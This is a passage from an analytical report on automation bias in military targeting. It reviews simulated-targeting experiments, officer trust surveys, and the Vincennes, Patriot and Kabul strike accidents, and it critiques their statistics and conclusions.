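Results from 2026 add little evidence about decision quality. In May, the Air Force linked three tools: one identified objects, one matched weapons to them and one wrote the plans. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, one officer said the team could do five or six tasks in the time that one had taken without the tools, which was up to an hour. Analysis of the data was still under way. Linking tools also lets errors build up. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time, independently, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

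Another DASH took place in July 2026. In the official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, Henley says that good teaming frees operators' attention, but gives no figures for speed or plan quality.

### Why a more reliable system can get less checking

As a system's errors become rarer, people are likely to catch a smaller share of them, which is known as the reliability paradox. Suppose an analyst takes two minutes to check a label. If one label in ten is wrong, a perfect checker finds a mistake every 20 minutes on average. If one in 100 is wrong, it takes more than three hours, and if one in 1,000 is wrong, about 33 hours, or four full shifts. An analyst who has found nothing for days will probably look less carefully, and may forget what a mistake looks like.

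The effect can cancel an improvement in the software, as these invented figures show.

| Wrong labels per 1,000 | Share the analyst catches | Wrong labels that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 30 | 10% | 27 |
| 10 | 10% | 9 |

Cutting the system's errors from 100 to 30 makes the final result worse if the analyst almost stops checking. Cutting them to 10 still improves it, but by a factor of about two instead of the ten expected if the analyst kept catching the same share of errors. A better system is usually still worth having, but it is a mistake to assume that the human check will work as well as it did with the worse one.

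War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, by two serving US officers and a policy researcher, takes its evidence from outside targeting. Studies show that drivers pay significantly less attention once a car's autopilot is on. Boeing saw some problems when testing the 737 Max but trusted its flight-control software because systems on earlier aircraft had been reliable, and the regulator accepted the company's judgement. Checking had therefore weakened long before a pilot was involved. Two of the aircraft later crashed, killing everyone on board. These examples show that attention can fall, but they don't measure how many wrong labels an image analyst would miss.

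People can also catch a smaller share of a system's errors as it improves, even if they stay fully attentive. Developers tend to remove the obvious mistakes first, so the ones that remain are more likely to fool a person as well. A tanker that a good model still misclassifies as a launcher may look very much like one to the operator too.

An analyst may have good reason to skip checks on a system that is wrong once in 1,000 labels. If each check takes two minutes, the unit would spend 33 hours for each mistake it caught. That would be a poor use of time if the mistake would send a drone to look at an empty barn, but worthwhile if it would cause a strike on a family's house. The unit should therefore decide how many labels to check based on both how often checks find mistakes and how much harm each missed mistake would do.

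## What do experiments on simulated targeting show?

Researchers can't plant wrong labels in a real strike to see whether the crew catches them, so they use simulations. Participants judge whether a building holds enemies or an aircraft is hostile, receive advice, and then judge again. The first answer shows what each person would have decided without the advice.

### Following random advice about whom to kill

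In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people pick targets for a simulated drone with a robot as their adviser. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol over each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its own answer, and the participant answered again. Finally, the participant chose whether to fire a missile, and was never told whether they had been right.

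The robot's advice was random and contradicted the participant in half the rounds, regardless of the correct answer. It had introduced itself by saying that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and it left the decisions to the participant. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

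| | 135 students | 423 US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions on firing that went against the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

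The fall in accuracy applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the other rounds, people nearly always kept their answers, so accuracy hardly changed. Over all 12 rounds, the students' accuracy fell from about 72% to about 63%, and the online group's from 65% to about 53%.

The averages imply that, after a disagreement, the students reversed about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their correct ones. If they had reversed both equally often, their accuracy after a disagreement would have been 46%, not 53.8%. For the second experiment, the same calculation implies that people reversed correct answers more often than wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite, so some of the figures may describe different sets of rounds.

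People relied on worthless advice, which fits the usual definition of automation bias. It is less clear whether they reasoned badly. They were working from memory of a symbol shown for under a second, and the students' confidence in their first answers averaged 55 out of 100. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Someone who thinks they have a 70% chance of being right and the robot has an 80% chance should side with the robot when the two disagree.

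Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, but the disagreements were weak evidence of this. Suppose a participant knows they are right 72% of the time. A robot that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would disagree with them in about 32% of rounds, and a robot that guessed would disagree in 50%. Six disagreements in 12 rounds are therefore only about 2.2 times as probable with the guessing robot as with the accurate one. A participant who began with a good opinion of the robot had little reason to drop it by the end. A crew that never finds out what it hit has the same difficulty judging its system, over a much longer period.

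Participants in both experiments were less likely to change their minds after identifying people as civilians than after identifying them as enemies. They seem to have been more reluctant to follow the robot when its advice meant killing someone, although many still did.

### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI follow it less blindly. The study involved about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft in partly hidden pictures. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser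 was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. After advice from the AI, the predicted chance of switching answers was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. People who know a little about AI trust it too much, while those who know nothing about it are wary and experts know when to doubt it.

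A lower switching rate doesn't by itself show better judgement, because the advice was as likely to be right as wrong. But another result does suggest better judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50%, no better than chance, to nearly 70% among those with the most background in AI.

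Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants got full marks on both knowledge questions, so the high-knowledge end of the curve is based on few people. The researchers also measured participants' background rather than assigning it, so the experts may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI. The curve is therefore weak evidence that a course on AI would move anyone along it. A short course might even move a wary beginner up to the peak.

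Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers. When an AI advised them, people who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

### What the West Point percentages measure

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared the results with those of the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets might have done worse, because officers who feel pressure to decide quickly may rely on a system more than civilians do, or better, because cadets learn about military technology and expect to use it in combat. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

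Both percentages look small partly because they are shares of a total that includes trials in which nobody could make this mistake. Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with AI advice in the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer against a guide. They divided by all of those trials, including the ones in which the advice was right. The table gives the share among trials with wrong advice, assuming that half the advice was wrong, as random assignment should have produced.

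| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Trials in which people switched to wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice (estimate) | 18% | 8% |
| Published rate for trials with wrong advice, after adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The adjusted rates come from a statistical model that covers only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups in practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The adjustment changed very little. Nearly all of the rise from 9.0% to 18.2% comes from leaving out the trials with right advice. The uncertainty ranges are 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians and 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, whose rate is based on only 20 mistakes.

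Even 18% understates how often people gave in to wrong advice, because wrong advice can spoil only an answer that was right to begin with. During practice, civilians got 52% of the aircraft right and cadets 77%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, civilians gave up a right answer in roughly 35% of the cases where wrong advice contradicted it, and cadets in roughly 10%.

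A more serious problem is that the figures for algorithm aversion seem too high. Kahn and colleagues report that civilians rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and cadets in 44.4%. If half the advice was right, each group rejected about 90% of the correct advice it received, which is hard to believe unless the count includes people who were right from the start. The researchers defined following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who correctly answered "enemy", saw the AI agree and kept the answer would apparently count as having rejected correct advice.

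Without those cases, the two groups may not be alike. Estimated again from the practice scores, about 200 of the cadets' 229 "rejections" would be agreement, compared with about 410 of the civilians' 718. The cadets could then have been less averse to the AI than the civilians, as Kahn and colleagues had predicted, but the estimate is too rough to confirm this. Including those cases also makes the paper's finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups unreliable.

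### Other explanations for the cadets' lower rate

The cadets had more training than the civilians, but the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so it can't separate the effect of training from the other differences between the groups. Defense One (2026) nevertheless credited training in its headline about the study.

The most obvious of these is skill. With only two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart loses almost nothing by switching, and should switch if they think the adviser is any good. The cadets had more to lose by switching. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, since someone with an 80% chance of getting each aircraft right will still score 60% or less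 about a quarter of the time. Adjusting for these scores therefore removes only part of a real difference in skill.

The two groups were also tested three years apart, the civilians in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. The first reason is sound, but the second is hard to reconcile with Horowitz and Kahn's curve, on which a small increase in background changes how often people switch. Civilians tested in 2025 might have followed the AI more than those tested in 2022, or less, depending on how much background they had to begin with. Kahn and colleagues also accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI must come from those three years.

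The cadets were also all at one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, and 45% of those invited completed the survey. Those who completed it may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

The cadets' response to the description of the adviser is better evidence of good judgement. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had been through extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the civilians. (Overall switching is about twice as high for both groups in the paper's summary tables, so the comparison is more reliable than the percentages themselves.) The better-tested adviser was no more accurate in this experiment, but a test record is usually informative elsewhere, so a person with calibrated reliance should respond to it. The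 cadets were also more sceptical of AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that it is on balance more accurate than people, while civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing.

The experiment tested only commission errors. Every adviser either gave a recommendation or was unreachable, and when an adviser was unreachable, people had no chance to revise their answer. Cadets who are good at rejecting a wrong label might be just as likely as anyone else to overlook a launcher that the system missed.

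### Why the rates differ between tasks

Holbrook's students reversed 58% of their answers, participants in the nine-country survey reversed 23%, and the cadets reversed far fewer. Much of this difference comes from how the percentages were calculated.

| Experiment | What counts | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, students | Reversing an identification | Rounds in which the robot disagreed | 58% |
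| Horowitz and Kahn | Changing an identification | All rounds with advice, from an AI or a person | 23% |
| Kahn and colleagues, civilians | Switching to wrong advice | Easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Switching to wrong advice | Easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% |

In the aircraft task, random advice also contradicts the first answer about half the time. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, switching in 23% of all rounds means switching in about 46% of disagreements. The students switched in 58% of disagreements, or about 30% of all rounds. On either measure, the gap between the two experiments is therefore much smaller than the gap between 58% and 23%.

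The experiments still differ in some ways. Holbrook's participants could not recheck the evidence, because the symbol had disappeared and the photograph gave no clue without it. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the wings and tail with a guide, and practice with feedback had given them some idea of their own ability. In the drone task, students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

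The robot also did more to persuade participants than a line of text would. It spoke and gestured, repeated its disagreement before the decision to fire, and thanked participants who changed their minds. This seems to have mattered little. In the second experiment, people reversed 68% of their answers when the humanoid robot disagreed, 69% when a talking machine that looked nothing like a person disagreed, and 65% when a robot showed its verdicts only in a text box during the task. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more effect on these decisions than the same robot on a screen.

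This suggests that an image analyst's reliance will vary with the image as well as with the analyst. An analyst with a sharp image and a recognition guide is in a similar position to the cadets. The same analyst with a few blurred frames and no second look is closer to Holbrook's students, so the cadets' 8% does not apply to that case.

### Would a human adviser have the same effect?

Holbrook's experiments can't show whether people deferred to the robot because it was a machine, since none of the participants had a human adviser. An unsure person might have deferred just as often to a colleague. The aircraft experiments allow this comparison, because the advice was worded the same whether its source was a person or a machine.

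In the nine-country survey, the human analyst's advice swayed people most when both advisers had been extensively tested, but the AI's advice swayed them more when both were still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even a partly tested algorithm to a partly trained analyst. Among the 702 younger civilians, the switching rate was 12.1% with the AI and 11.1% with the human analyst. Among the cadets, it was 6.5% with the AI and 6.1% with the analyst. Neither difference was statistically significant. With thousands of trials, a gap of much more than three percentage points is unlikely in either group, though for the cadets a three-point gap would be about half the analyst's 6.1% rate.

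*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested advisers whom people knew, whereas the advisers in the experiments above were strangers who gave one-line recommendations. For three months, 62 US military cadets on a strategy course worked through command-and-control exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats. Researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a robot assistant and 21 to a human one.

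The cadets then had to choose how deaths in an invented war would be divided between soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from the deaths of all the soldiers and no civilians, about 6 million people, to the deaths of all the civilians and no soldiers, about 4 million. The cadets chose first on their own, again after their adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, and a third time after the same adviser recommended the fewest civilian deaths.

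| | Robot adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choice after the first advice | 20 of 41 (49%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Of these, changed again after the opposite advice | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

The percentages are nearly identical, but the groups were too small to show that the two advisers were equally persuasive. The margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points either way, so the robot could have been considerably more or less persuasive than the human. The study does show that the robot's advice still had some influence after people had spent three months with it.

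The experiment also lacked a group that answered three times without advice. Some people change their minds just because they are asked again, and they may take a request to reconsider as a hint that their first answer was wrong. There is some evidence against this explanation, because everyone who changed their answer after the second round of advice moved in the direction it recommended. If repetition alone had caused the changes, some cadets should have moved the other way. But cadets already leaned towards protecting civilians, and the advice to do so always came second, so the order may have made that advice look more influential than it was. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first advice, 16 returned to their original answer after the second.

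A shift in cadets' answers to this dilemma is not automation bias either, because the question has no agreed right answer. The advice may have reminded some cadets of a consideration that they then took seriously. In their written explanations, the cadets mostly gave reasons such as the number of deaths or the duties of soldiers, and fewer than one in ten said they had simply followed the adviser.

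The strongest evidence for an effect specific to machines comes from outside targeting. In Glickman and Sharot's face task, people switched to a model's answers three times as often as to other people's. But the model's answers also differed from the human ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source as cleanly as giving identical advice with different labels does. Participants' beliefs about the source also had some influence in the face task.

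Together, the targeting experiments suggest that people respond mostly to how competent an adviser seems, and that the word "AI" is one sign of competence among others. This does not make the bias less dangerous. If people are swayed as much by a human adviser as by software, an analyst who confidently identifies a launcher should get the same scrutiny as a label on a screen. Replacing the software with a person would not by itself solve the problem.

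But a model's mistakes spread differently from a human adviser's. Suppose 20 targeting cells each have a human adviser, and each adviser has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a certain type of tanker for a launcher. On average, two cells will get wrong advice, and the other 18 may notice the discrepancy. If all 20 cells instead use one model with a 10% chance of making the same mistake, there is a 90% chance that no cell gets wrong advice and a 10% chance that every cell does. The average is still two, but when the model is wrong, no cell has a different answer to compare. People who defer to a model exactly as much as they would to a colleague can therefore still make a much larger mistake together.

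### What officers say they trust

The people who will decide how to use these systems are more senior than cadets. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55. Each read nine short descriptions of AI that the US Army might use in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in features such as the AI's purpose and precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

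Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 in the descriptions with the most deaths. International regulation raised trust. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, although writers on an AI arms race might expect it to.

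Lushenko interprets these results as scepticism that contradicts the picture of soldiers who defer to machines without question. In *Trust but verify*, an earlier commentary apparently on the same survey, Lushenko (2024) wrote that service members question the merits of human-machine teaming. The officers did distinguish sensibly between systems. But most of the averages lie between 0.58 and 0.70, on the trusting side of the scale, so "sceptical" describes the conditions they put on their trust better than their overall attitude.

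The survey also measured trust, not reliance, and the cadets with the robot adviser show how much the two can differ. Several wrote that a machine should not give moral advice, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet as a group they changed their answers after its advice about as often as those with a human adviser.

The survey also told officers how many civilians had died and how much the system had contributed to the mission. An operator has to decide before knowing either. The answers show which systems officers would want to adopt, which matters for buying and regulating such systems, but they give little evidence of whether officers would catch a wrong nomination.

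### From students and cadets to serving crews

The participants in these experiments were university students, online volunteers, members of the public, cadets and officers at staff colleges, so the results do not measure how often a serving crew follows a wrong label. The experiments can show that an influence exists and what strengthens it, because random assignment supports such conclusions even when the participants differ from serving crews. If seeing a robot disagree makes students abandon correct answers, it would do the same to serving crews unless some specific feature of military work prevented it.

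The rates are much less likely to carry over. Horowitz and Kahn defended testing members of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from anyone else. The West Point results cast doubt on this, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. Cadets may differ from working crews just as much. Kahn and colleagues call for tests with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers.

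Some differences should make crews more resistant than the people in these studies. Crews know the equipment and have more practice, and in the aircraft task the people who did best during practice switched least. Crews can also often ask for another picture or consult a colleague, while participants in Holbrook and colleagues' task had no way to look for more evidence. Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to reproduce military procedures.

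Other differences between the experiments and real operations should make crews more vulnerable. The advisers in these experiments gave wrong advice about half the time, over ten or 12 rounds. A fielded system should be right far more often, so its operators may check it less, as in the reliability paradox. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for that habit to form. Tossell's three-month programme was long enough for people to get used to an adviser, but the researchers measured moral choices, not whether people detected errors.

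Crews also work under orders and in teams, whereas every participant here decided alone. A sergeant who doubts a label may have to persuade an officer who has already briefed it to a commander. A team might catch more mistakes than one person would, or each member might assume that someone else had checked.

The West Point design could partly answer these questions if researchers used it with serving analysts on their own equipment. They could take old cases with known answers, make most of the labels right and a few wrong, and leave out some boxes to test for omission errors. Telling half the analysts that the labels came from a colleague would show whether attributing them to a machine made any difference. The study would need to record far more than 20 mistakes, and if wrong labels were as rare as they are in service, that would take far more than ten rounds per person.

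## What do air defence accidents and the 2021 Kabul strike show?

The experiments did not test serving crews, but such crews have made fatal errors with real systems. Air defence equipment records what its sensors detect, so investigators can compare the data with what the crew believed. Their reports describe one crew that disregarded correct data and others that accepted wrong data. US forces killed ten civilians in the 2021 Kabul strike, and no public account suggests that a machine's recommendation misled the forces.

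### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. It carried Aegis, the US Navy's radar and weapons system for air defence. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft.

Aircraft answer an electronic query with a code. Any aircraft can send a "Mode III" code, but only military ones send "Mode II". The table follows the timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which combines the ship's data tapes with testimony.

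| Time (GMT) | What the system recorded | What the crew believed | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending Mode III | Unknown, assumed enemy | Began tracking it |
| 06:50 | Mode III only, at 6,160 feet | Possible F-14 fighter, after an operator saw a Mode II code that Iranian F-14s had used | Labelled it "F-14" on a main display |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet | A closing F-14, though one officer called out that it might be an airliner | Told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
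| 06:52 | 8,400 feet, rising to 10,000 | An F-14 that was ignoring warnings | Held fire at 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 11,000 feet, rising to 12,000 | An F-14 descending towards the ship | Decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 13,500 feet at impact | An attacking F-14 | Fired two missiles |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator read it on a separate indicator, which picked up signals from a fixed distance until someone changed the setting by hand. The operator left it set to the distance of Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The investigators think a military aircraft on the ground there answered the query and unusual atmospheric conditions carried its signal to the ship. The ship's main computer never attached a military code to the airliner. The operator made that connection, and most of the operations room accepted it.

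The report of a descent is harder to explain, because the coordinator who made it had a screen that showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts evidence to fit what they expect. The inquiry also offers simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out the falling range and listeners may have mistaken it for altitude, or the coordinator may have mixed up the two numbers on the screen.

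The captain's air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the report on and later said he had no reason to doubt the people who made it. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude. While the wrong belief spread, members of the same crew were reading out the correct altitude in radio warnings to the aircraft: 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

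The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered and could have attacked from its real altitude. The inquiry concluded only that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied solely on the system's data.

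The inquiry doesn't support later claims that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) makes this claim, and Kahn and colleagues repeat it in their West Point paper as an example of algorithm aversion. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Aegis recorded a climb and a Mode III code, but the code was weak evidence that the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed airline routes.

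The crew first accepted a misleading reading from one device and then overlooked correct readings on others. The inquiry does not describe them as distrusting their equipment. "Disregarding correct data" fits the overlooked readings, but algorithm aversion would mean that they had considered the system's advice and rejected it.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and heard Vincennes call it an F-14. The captain of Sides judged the aircraft no threat, citing its path relative to his ship, what an F-14 could do to a ship, the absence of radar emissions and past experience. Two of his crew thought it was a pilgrimage flight. A naval crew could therefore read the evidence differently that morning, but Sides was not in the aircraft's path or manoeuvring hard in a gun battle.

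### The Patriot losses

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system classified two allied aircraft as missiles, and its crews shot both down. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the engagement.

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The object seemed to be coming straight at them. They queried it electronically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

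The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was based on types from around the world and was broad enough to include a Tornado descending to land. The aircraft's transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew saw little of the wider air picture.

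The query was a weaker check than it seemed because the software had already used the lack of a reply, among other features, to classify the track as a missile. When the crew asked again and heard nothing, they were largely counting the same evidence twice. Waiting would have given them new evidence, and the British board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

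A Patriot shot down the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, near Karbala on 2 April, killing its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery reported the jet as a missile, and the command centre designated it as one. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front reached the same conclusion. The matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch.

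The weight the second report deserved depends on whether it was independent of the first. To illustrate, suppose the odds of a missile were 1 to 50 and one battery's report had a likelihood ratio of 20.

| Reports | Final odds | Probability of a missile |
|---|---|---|
| One battery | 20/50 | 29% |
| Two batteries, with independent errors | 400/50 | 89% |
| Two batteries, the second repeating the first one's error | 20/50 | 29% |

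Two radars in different places can correct some of each other's errors, but batteries that use the same rules may misclassify the same aircraft. Central Command's public summary did not explain why the batteries mistook the jet for a missile, so outsiders can't tell which row is closer to what happened.

Friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles during a campaign with about 41,000 coalition sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine engagements of real missiles. The board called Patriot's operating procedures largely automatic and thought they suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

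The crews accepted wrong data, but that alone doesn't show automation bias. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed their rules of engagement, and Central Command found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Ministry of Defence found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

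*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. This information never reached crew training, so operators could not adjust their reliance on the system to account for the weakness. Hawley uses the term automation bias but warns against blaming operators too much for problems that began years earlier with designers, trainers and commanders.

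Patriot crews also had reason to fear doing nothing. A 1992 General Accounting Office report, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, found that a software fault had kept a battery at Dhahran from tracking and intercepting an Iraqi Scud. A general rule to doubt the system would not have helped there, because the crew needed to know about a missile the system was failing to track.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

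Three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces were looking for a second attacker. They had received intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one by drone for about eight hours, interpreted the driver's stops and the containers he loaded as preparations for an attack, and fired a missile when he parked in a courtyard. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine others, seven of them children.

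The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and announced his findings that November. He attributed the mistake to errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, and found no violation of the law of war. People had misinterpreted accurate video, which showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, although Said stressed that the child was easy to miss.

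The crew in Kabul had hundreds of times as long to decide as the one that fired on the Tornado, but extra time helps only if people read new evidence fairly. In another illustrative example, an analyst starts with a 10% chance that a driver is a bomber, then sees ten ordinary events that are equally likely whether or not the driver is one. The estimate should stay at 10%. If the analyst treats each event as 1.5 times as likely when the driver is a bomber, the estimate rises to about 86%, and a longer watch would raise it further.

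The Kabul strike therefore shows that removing AI from targeting would not remove this kind of error. It doesn't show whether AI would have made the strike more or less likely. An AI system could have searched for other white Corollas, or found more footage that seemed to confirm the suspicion.

### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, writing for CSET, use the Patriot and Aegis accidents to compare the US Army and Navy. Both systems can identify and engage a target automatically or leave those steps to people. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics said Patriot training relied on rote drills. The Navy involved several qualified officers and sailors in identifying a contact, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. Navy training also emphasised that equipment could fail and that the crew was responsible. Kahn, Probasco and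 Kinoshita conclude that the Army relied more on automation than the Navy, which favoured human judgement.

Other sources support the account of the Army. According to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied.

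The evidence about the Navy is weaker. The training manual that the comparison quotes dates from 1991, three years after Vincennes fired. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary responded to the shootdown by announcing psychological testing for operators and changes to Aegis displays. The manual may therefore reflect lessons from the accident rather than the culture that preceded it.

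The manual also doesn't encourage restraint. It warns that the equipment for electronic queries may be faulty, but tells crews to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and they don't receive the correct reply. A Patriot crew following that advice would still have fired on the Tornado.

Both services had also neglected practice with false alarms. The Ministry of Defence found that Patriot training had focused on recognising threats. The Vincennes inquiry recommended exercises in which some incoming targets behaved like airliners.

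Three accidents are far too few to compare the safety of the two approaches. If Patriot and Aegis crews had equal exposure and were equally likely to cause an accident, at least two of three accidents would still involve Patriot half the time. Their exposure also differed. The accidents happened 15 years apart, in different wars, and Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide. The Army may have preferred automatic operation because of that job, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of the mission.

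Crews within the same service also behaved differently. The crews of the Sides and the Vincennes served in the same Navy but judged the same aircraft differently. The Army sent up to 40 Patriot fire units to Iraq, and only three batteries feature in the accounts of the two losses. The training that Patriot crews shared may explain why the whole force was vulnerable, but it can't explain why these batteries made the mistake and others did not.

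The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that leaning towards human judgement doesn't eliminate the risk, and Vincennes alone is enough to show this. The Patriot losses likewise show that having a person confirm an engagement doesn't always stop a wrong one. Neither case shows how often human checks work.

### Hindsight, secrecy and missing cases

When investigators examined Vincennes's data, they already knew that the aircraft was an airliner, so they could easily see which readings mattered. The crew had to pick out those readings amid gunfire and competing reports. The crew's memories were also unreliable. Several remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet, and the ship's report to its superiors gave that figure. The tapes show that the aircraft reached that height while falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

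Hindsight can also affect the question a study asks. The general who asked for Hawley's study already suspected "absolute trust in automation" and wanted to know how the losses had become almost inevitable. The study reached a similar conclusion and may well be right, since it drew on test reports from before the war. But a fair test would also examine batteries that held their fire when the system classified a friendly aircraft as a missile.

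Secrecy and missing data make the official explanations hard to check. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary says that there is often too little data to establish exact causes. The published Vincennes inquiry leaves out the rules of engagement and details of recent F-14 patrols. The ship's equipment didn't record what the captain and the air-defence adviser had called up on their displays, so testimony is the only evidence for part of the sequence of events.

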